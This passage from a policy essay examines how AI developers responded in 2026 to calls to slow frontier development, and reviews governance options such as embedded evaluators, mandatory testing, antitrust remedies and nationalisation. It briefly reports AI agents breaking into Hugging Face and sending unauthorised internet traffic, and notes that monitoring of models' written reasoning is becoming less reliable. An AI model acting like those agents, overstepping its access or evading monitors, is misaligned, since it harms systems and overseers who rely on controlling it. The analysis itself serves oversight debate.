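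The new monitoring may be a bigger burden on OpenAI than the pause was. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used by the monitored models. If those models used half of its research compute (a figure assumed for illustration), monitoring would add 10 percent to the total. Over a year, that would equal about five weeks of the company's research compute.

Some of the steps are also weaker evidence of willingness to pause than others. A company has to repair a test environment that has just leaked, whatever its chief executive thinks about the pace of AI. Holding back the largest run is better evidence, because OpenAI linked that decision to the model's behaviour as well as to security repairs.

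OpenAI had pledged to pause development at the Critical level until it had better controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting its safety framework just as its models approached or reached that level. OpenAI described the rewrite as part of a general tightening. Most of the document dated from 2023, so there was a case for revising it, but rewriting it also gave the company a chance to loosen a limit that had begun to matter.

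### The September essays

On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist went further than the company had in August. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no developer had solved alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, and its tests showed that this was becoming less reliable. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards, and he promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

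Pachocki did not think greatly speeding up AI research was right for the field as a whole. But OpenAI was directing its own research towards self-improving AI because he believed nothing else would keep it at the frontier. He thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other people's AI. On the day his essay appeared, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern".

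In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed: AI's growing role in its own development and the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense to him because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

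Amodei proposed three steps: every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first, which lets outsiders check a slowdown but does not cause one. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination among companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law does restrict agreements between rivals to hold back products, but it does not stop one company from slowing down alone.

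Other leaders quickly agreed. Musk wrote, "Dario is right," according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Altman also agreed and said he would commit to similar outside oversight. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, also includes Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, among those who agreed. Altman was more specific three days later, when he said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people could control it.

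### Officials who refused to slow down

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already rejected a pause on 8 September. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

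Bessent's objection applies to a pause by the United States alone. The July petition had asked for international tools that would let countries slow down together and check one another. He may doubt that such checks could work, but he would need to show why, since his argument assumes how China would answer a verifiable offer that no one has yet made. Later in September, the White House and China agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

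Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that officials privately admitted a completely hands-off approach could not last. After the June export order against Anthropic, officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to some versions. The administration was therefore willing to interrupt a company's sales over a specific security fear, by controlling when particular models were released and who could buy them, but it would not support a general limit on scaling.

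Some state politicians wanted developers to act without waiting for the federal government. In a letter of 4 September, the New York State Assembly (2026) asked them to immediately negotiate a pacing agreement with each other, with outside verification. No such agreement is publicly known. Developers have a legal excuse for hesitating, because New York cannot exempt them from federal competition law, but they could have asked the federal government for an exemption covering a specific draft agreement.

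### Employees who left, stayed or lost their jobs

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned four days before Amodei published his essay. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had expected to be more cautious. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and accused both of "gambling with our lives". He had also signed the July petition. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, mentions the resignation as background to the essay. The timing alone does not show that the resignation prompted Amodei to write. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objects that Coxon did not explain what anyone should do about the danger.

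Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon but kept his job. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. His case shows that people can work for a company that builds a technology they sincerely fear, so leaders who keep building AI may also be sincere when they warn about it.

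In October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found a "breach of trust" because the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. All three feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside the company.

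Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules covered it. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, so it did not simply want to keep METR out, but it may still have wanted to control what METR learned and from whom. Wang had also signed the July petition, but so had hundreds of her colleagues, and there is no public evidence that her signature played a part.

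### Releases and spending after the warnings

Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside evaluators in, as Amodei and Altman had promised, and six companies have accepted voluntary audits under the White House Accord. These steps change safeguards, but scaling and releases look much the same as before. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, ranked first. Anthropic also arranged to borrow from Broadcom for chips and raised a record sum on the stock market. By December OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. Three days after Musk declared that Amodei was right, Fortune ran a headline about Musk overseeing xAI's biggest expansion yet.

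Some of this was already under way when the essays appeared. Models released in November may have finished most of their training by September, and developers can use rented chips for safety research or to serve customers. Amodei had also warned that progress would "still seem fast". Three months is therefore too short to judge scaling, but long enough for a company to delay a release.

In November, Amodei (2026) clarified his position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a law that would limit the speed of self-improvement, and said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the law's principles voluntarily. This position is compatible with Anthropic's June request for a way to pause, since a company can want the ability to pause without wanting to use it. But it makes a pause by Anthropic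 look unlikely unless Amodei comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely.

### Why the warnings changed so little

The leaders say they would like to slow down but cannot do it alone. This explanation fits the prisoner's dilemma, the size of the contracts and Bessent's refusal, but it is less convincing for small delays. Anthropic had enough cash for a short pause, and OpenAI took one without an obvious loss of customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Anthropic's strategy of leading the field so that others copy its safety practices. Leading also makes rivals go faster, and he points out that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place.

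Critics suspect that the statements serve the companies. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists their complaints about the July petition, including that the developers want rules that favour them and are asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. A slowdown that bound everyone would help the leading companies stay ahead, and Amodei wrote that it would provide time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

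O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer and signatory, answers in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knows who signed was sincere. His word is decent evidence about ordinary employees, 267 of whom signed anonymously and so gained no publicity, but it is little evidence about executives. A leader who truly fears a race while winning it can also have both sincere and self-interested reasons to ask for a slowdown.

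The most damaging evidence comes from Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member and critic of the industry, who pointed to OpenAI's lobbying to weaken or defeat bills that would require outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Fear of rivals does not explain this well, because such a law would also bind OpenAI's American competitors. OpenAI may have objected to the wording or to having different rules in each state, and Bores's post was too short to give a full account. The charge does not apply to Anthropic, which supports binding rules and opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further.

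A third possibility is that the leaders meant what they said and acted on it, but in small ways. This best fits OpenAI, which delayed some work, spent more on monitoring and then released Astra. Musk agreed with slowing down but expanded, and there is no comparable step by him on record.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

| Observation | Leaders held back by others | Statements that serve the company | Real but small steps |
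|---|---|---|---|
| A bill that binds every developer | They support it, even at some cost | They praise the goal and lobby against the bill | They support mild versions |
| A clear lead over rivals | They use it to slow down | They use it to win customers | They test for a few weeks longer |
| New compute contracts | They pay extra for the right to cancel | They commit to as much as they can finance | They change little |
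| A rival's offer to slow down together | They accept if they can verify it | They find reasons to refuse | They accept limits that cost little |

The last row is the most useful because it removes the excuse that a company would be slowing down alone. A developer could publish an offer to cap its next training run if named rivals did the same and let inspectors check. If the rivals refused, the developer would lose almost nothing. Apart from the legal risk, a leader who wanted a slowdown would therefore have little reason not to make the offer.

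OpenAI could also publish better figures on its own pause, showing how many days it delayed Astra, how much compute stood idle or moved to other work, and whether any customers left. If these losses were small, competition is a weaker excuse for refusing to pause again. If they were large, the company gave up more than its release schedule suggests. The most revealing disclosure would be when OpenAI restarted its largest training run, and whether it did so because it had the evidence it was waiting for or because a rival was catching up.

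## Precedents and proposals for changing who controls AI

OpenAI decided for itself what to pause in August 2026, and it can decide when to restart. A new chief executive would inherit that power, but a new law or contract could let someone outside the company stop a training run or a release. The US government has previously changed who controls an important technology. In 1946 it took nuclear energy into public ownership, and in 1956 it made Bell, the telephone monopoly, share its patents.

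### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission of five members appointed by the president. The Commission took ownership of all fissionable material in the country (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs and reactors) and every plant that could make enough of it for a weapon, and private owners received compensation. Nobody else could build or use equipment that ran on atomic energy without a licence. The law also cancelled patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissionable material. Anyone who passed on secret data intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

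Putting nuclear technology under the Atomic Energy Commission removed it from the control of competing companies and their investors, but did not end rivalry between states. The Commission concentrated at first on military uses, according to a Department of Energy history, and its work produced sophisticated weapons and made a fleet of nuclear submarines possible.

The government's monopoly on technical information held back civilian use of nuclear energy because companies could not get the information they needed, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010). Congress ended the monopoly in 1954, mainly because it feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission had warned of a "nuclear power race" the year before.

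The 1954 law gave the Commission three jobs: building weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock judge that one agency could not do all three. In 1956, for example, the Commission let a group of electricity companies start building a new type of reactor in Michigan even though its panel of outside experts had reservations.

Walker and Wellock wrote their history for the agency that now regulates nuclear power, and they offer no comparison to show how fast private companies would have moved without the 1946 law. Many electricity companies hesitated even after 1954 because reactors were expensive and promised no quick profit, so secrecy was not the only obstacle. The history is better evidence of what happened inside the Commission, where the duty to promote the technology tended to outweigh the duty to make it safe.

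### The decree that opened Bell's patents

In 1956 the Bell System, made up of the American Telephone & Telegraph Company and its subsidiaries, ran 98 percent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities. One subsidiary, Western Electric, made more than 90 percent of telephone equipment and sold it to Bell's own operating companies. The government had sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from the rest of Bell and split Western Electric into three competitors. The Department of Defense lobbied hard against a break-up because it considered Bell vital to national defence. The Justice Department settled for requiring Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of other industries.

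In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017), Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues estimated the effect of this settlement, known as a consent decree. The decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. Over the next five years, other companies' patents cited Bell's 17 percent more often than they otherwise would have. The increase was 32 percent for start-ups and individual inventors and about 6 percent for large, old companies.

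None of the increase came in telephone equipment, the market the government had wanted to open. Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so rivals had almost nobody to sell to, even with free access to Bell's patents.

This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the 1946 law. In the published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other companies and found that the gain lasted. Citations are an imperfect measure of innovation, but a general boom in electronics would not easily explain the contrast between telephones and other industries.

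The decree sped innovation up, which matters to anyone who wants to slow AI down. Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chip maker Intel, said that the lawsuit had allowed the commercial semiconductor industry "to really get started". The military also strongly influenced both cases. Security concerns helped bring nuclear technology under state ownership and, ten years later, helped prevent Bell from being broken up.

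### A test for who can say no

Moving control to another organisation does not guarantee that anyone can stop a dangerous decision. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action in time to change the outcome. Those people must also be accountable if they fail to act. An organisation that can only warn, audit or publish does not have control in this sense.

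Rosenbacke and colleagues want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Which person inside the organisation can stop a decision, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsider reviews the decision, and what powers does that outsider have in a dispute?
3. What will the organisation do once AI systems produce new ones too quickly for people to review?

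A proper answer includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else could measure, and a power to stop, which someone has used or tested. A company may also admit that nobody has used or tested that power. For the third question, each developer would publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. The gap can matter a great deal. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

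A company could publish all this without slowing down. Giving an outsider the power to stop training is harder, because the first company to agree would be at a disadvantage. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest that a contract granting this power take effect only once a set number of developers have signed it.

To support their approach, they collected fifty older ways of saying no, from the football referee to the cord that lets any worker halt a Toyota assembly line. They coded each by the question or measure it illustrates, and they report that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. Their table lists each mechanism's name, codes, main idea and a reference, but not who started it or whether anyone else had to agree, so readers cannot use it to check that finding. Some entries seem to contradict it. The inspections of missile sites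 that began under a 1987 treaty required both the United States and the Soviet Union to agree, and an international committee set the modern capital rules for banks.

More seriously, Rosenbacke and colleagues chose mechanisms that people still remember, so single rules that one organisation adopted and everyone else ignored would mostly be missing from the sample. They describe the examples as illustrations, not as evidence that the mechanisms would work for AI. Three of the four researchers also disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. The fifty examples are therefore weak support for the claim that small first steps grow, but the three questions do not depend on the examples and are a good way to compare proposals.

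| Proposal | What an outsider could stop | Pressure it eases | Pressure it leaves or worsens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly | Rivalry, if companies trust the reports | Leaves capital |
| Mandatory testing | A release | Rivalry and capital | May worsen security pressure |
| Antitrust remedies | A merger or an exclusive contract | Capital | Worsens rivalry |
| A single government-led project | Training, if its board is independent | Rivalry at home, and capital | Worsens security pressure |
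| Nationalisation | Whatever Congress or a court can block | Capital | Worsens security pressure |
| Public shareholdings | Nothing, unless the shares carry special rights | None directly | May worsen capital pressure |

### Evaluators with a desk but no brake

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun to receive access much like an employee's. The six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive details. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. They also publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential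 information and ask for delays.

METR's earlier work at Anthropic gives an idea of what such access can achieve. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's review corrected the public account, but readers still could not see most of the evidence, and the research continued.

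Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place in banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for money, can escalate from questions to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues more harshly that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially, but these conditions do not cover social ties.

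Even an overseer with real powers may not use them. Switzerland's bank supervisor had extensive powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Embedded evaluators are most useful for easing competitive pressure between developers. In a trust dilemma, each developer would hold back if it were confident the others would too, and outsiders with access to several companies could provide that assurance. Evaluators can do little about financial pressure, because a company that needs revenue can release a model despite a critical report.

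### Testing before release

In June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a law modelled on the rules for aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the risks were unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the release. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government licensed and inspected.

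This would ease pressure from both competitors and investors. Every American developer above the threshold would have to wait for its results, so developers would lose less ground to rivals by being cautious. A chief executive could also tell investors that the law did not allow an earlier release. Foreign developers would escape the rule unless it also covered models they offered in the United States.

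A test before release comes too late for some dangers. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was an unreleased research model, so a ban on its release would not have prevented the break-in. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that someone could also steal or misuse a model before its release. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would start oversight earlier, with large training runs. Developers would first notify the government of these runs, then submit a risk assessment, and might eventually need approval before they could begin. Companies that refused would lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. Of these regulatory proposals, requiring approval before training would give officials the most direct control over the speed of scaling.

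The same power could worsen the pressure from security agencies. A government that wanted different terms for military use could hint that a developer's next test might go badly. Amodei, whose company had by then spent months fighting the Pentagon, wants the law to cover only the four risks and to guard against political favouritism. The aircraft comparison also shows that, even when tests are mandatory, a regulator can end up relying on the company it is supposed to check. The American aviation regulator let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people.

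### Whether safety rules protect the largest companies

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence technology company Palantir and a small investor in Anthropic, objects that safety rules would help the companies now leading. In *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*, Brock (2026) reports that Lonsdale criticised people close to Anthropic and at OpenAI for funding groups that campaign for stricter regulation. Lonsdale said he did not want "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", though he accepted that safety is "a real thing".

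Belfield's reply to the argument about costs is that rules applying only above a high compute threshold would affect perhaps five to ten of the world's largest companies and no one else. The threshold would rise over time. For a company that can afford a frontier training run, compliance would add little to the cost.

The reply is weaker for a company that has only just reached the threshold. If each round of testing cost $50 million (an invented figure), it would add 0.5 percent to the cost of a $10 billion training run, but 10 percent to that of a $500 million run. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that large developers absorb such fixed costs most easily, and suggest stricter rules for more capable models and supervisory services that smaller companies could share. A threshold would also become a poor measure of danger if better methods let companies train dangerous models with much less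 compute.

Exempting small companies would not settle Lonsdale's worry about who writes the rules, because a threshold set with the leaders' help could still contain definitions that suit the leaders. Congress or a regulator would have to set the tests without giving the tested companies the final say. Rejecting all rules would not take power away from large companies either, because they would keep setting their own.

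### What antitrust remedies could change

A competition authority could ask a court to make cloud companies sell their stakes in AI developers, end exclusive contracts, or sell computing to every developer on equal terms. It could also try to make a dominant developer license its technology, as Bell had to. These remedies would reduce the power of investors and suppliers. A court could also block a merger that would put two leading developers under one management.

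The Bell case suggests that licensing would help newcomers only if they could also reach customers and get essential supplies. A start-up with free access to a leading developer's training methods would still need chips, electricity and a place on the large cloud platforms. Equal access to computing might therefore do more for new competitors than open patents would.

More competitors would probably make the race harder to slow. In Gan's model, each additional racing lab makes a catastrophe more likely. Antitrust remedies would spread decisions among more people but would not give any of them the power to stop a rival's unsafe training run. A government that wanted both more competition and more caution would have to combine these remedies with safety rules for every developer.

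### A single project and public ownership

A single project and nationalisation are different. The government could run one project with private companies as contractors, or it could buy several developers and let them continue separately.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the Defense Production Act might be used to create a single project. The president could make companies accept contracts and could direct scarce computing power to the project, possibly leaving too little for large training runs elsewhere. This would come close to banning private frontier development without nationalising any company. Whether the Act allows this is disputed, especially without approval from Congress and the courts.

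Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project would be a good idea but lists ways to make one safer. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject the training of new models, which is more power to stop development than any evaluator now working at an AI company has. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to show that it was safe before each new stage.

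The Atomic Energy Commission's record gives reason to doubt that such a board would use its power. It also supports Forethought's worry that a government would struggle to pause a project it had created to win a race. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has already recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to" artificial general intelligence. Such a programme would end rivalry among American developers and free them from investors, but it would also give security officials much more influence, could intensify competition with China, and would not remove the risk of a coup by its leaders.

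Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, which would be more legitimate than a project run by one state or by large technology companies. Allied governments could also object to decisions that an American agency would approve for itself. Belfield accepts that building such institutions could take years or decades, which may be too long given how fast AI is progressing.

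Nationalising Anthropic and OpenAI would cost far more than the 1946 transfer to the Atomic Energy Commission, because the army had run the Manhattan Project and the government already owned much of what the commission took over. At their valuations from the spring of 2026, the two companies together would cost about $1.8 trillion. The state would also take on their computing contracts and could not force their researchers to stay. It could wait longer for a return than private shareholders can, but a president who treated AI as a security race might use that freedom to scale faster. The remaining outside checks would be Congress, which could withhold money, and the courts, which could stop unlawful acts but would seldom judge whether a lawful policy was wise.

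### What a public stake would buy

*AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) compares ways that three companies' leaders have suggested to share the money from AI. Anthropic pledged 5 percent of its shares to a fund for public benefit. If the company were worth $2 trillion, the fund would have $100 billion, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment. Altman has suggested giving the US government 5 percent of OpenAI through a national investment fund, which could pay Americans returns directly, as Alaska's fund pays its residents. Musk promised every American child a share in SpaceX, a gift worth $10.5 billion at the October price.

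None of this would give the public any say over a release or a training run. Anthropic's founders would outvote the fund even if all the fund's shares carried votes. The OpenAI Foundation would still appoint every OpenAI director, and Musk would keep his majority at SpaceX. A small stake gives the state real influence only if it carries special rights, as China's golden shares do.

A government stake could make officials less willing to slow a company down, because the government would share some of the investors' interest in fast growth. At OpenAI's March valuation, a 5 percent stake was worth about $43 billion. If a mandatory pause cut the company's value by a tenth, the public fund would lose about $4 billion, and the officials who ordered the pause would have to explain the loss. This conflict of interest is weaker if the fund pays the money directly to citizens and regulators have no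 part in running it, but voters who receive the payments might still object to a pause.

### What the new Congress could do from January 2027

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Donald Trump remains president and, according to VandeHei and Allen, "has no interest in new regulations". Congress needs his signature, or two-thirds of both houses, to pass a law. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to reach him. Mandatory testing, a board with power over training runs and a government stake in OpenAI would probably all require legislation.

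Congressional committees can investigate without the president's consent. The law firm WilmerHale said in its November note *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that it expected hearings and subpoenas. A committee could demand the full terms of the eight military agreements that Senator Warren had asked for, or the evidence that Anthropic kept out of METR's public reports. It could also make executives say under oath who can stop a training run and whether anyone ever has. The government might resist by citing secrecy, and a company might go to court, but a refusal would become public.

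Congress also controls federal spending. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that lawmakers require suppliers to answer the three questions before the government buys from them. Congress could put this requirement in the annual defence bill, which is harder for a president to veto than a separate AI bill. When Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him. The requirement would apply to OpenAI, Google and the other military suppliers, but to Anthropic only if the Pentagon stopped excluding it.

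A narrower bill could exempt developers from competition law when they agree on limits that outsiders can verify. It would impose no duty on any company and create no new agency, though Trump might still veto it as a step towards a slowdown. If it passed, developers could no longer cite competition law as a reason not to negotiate such limits.
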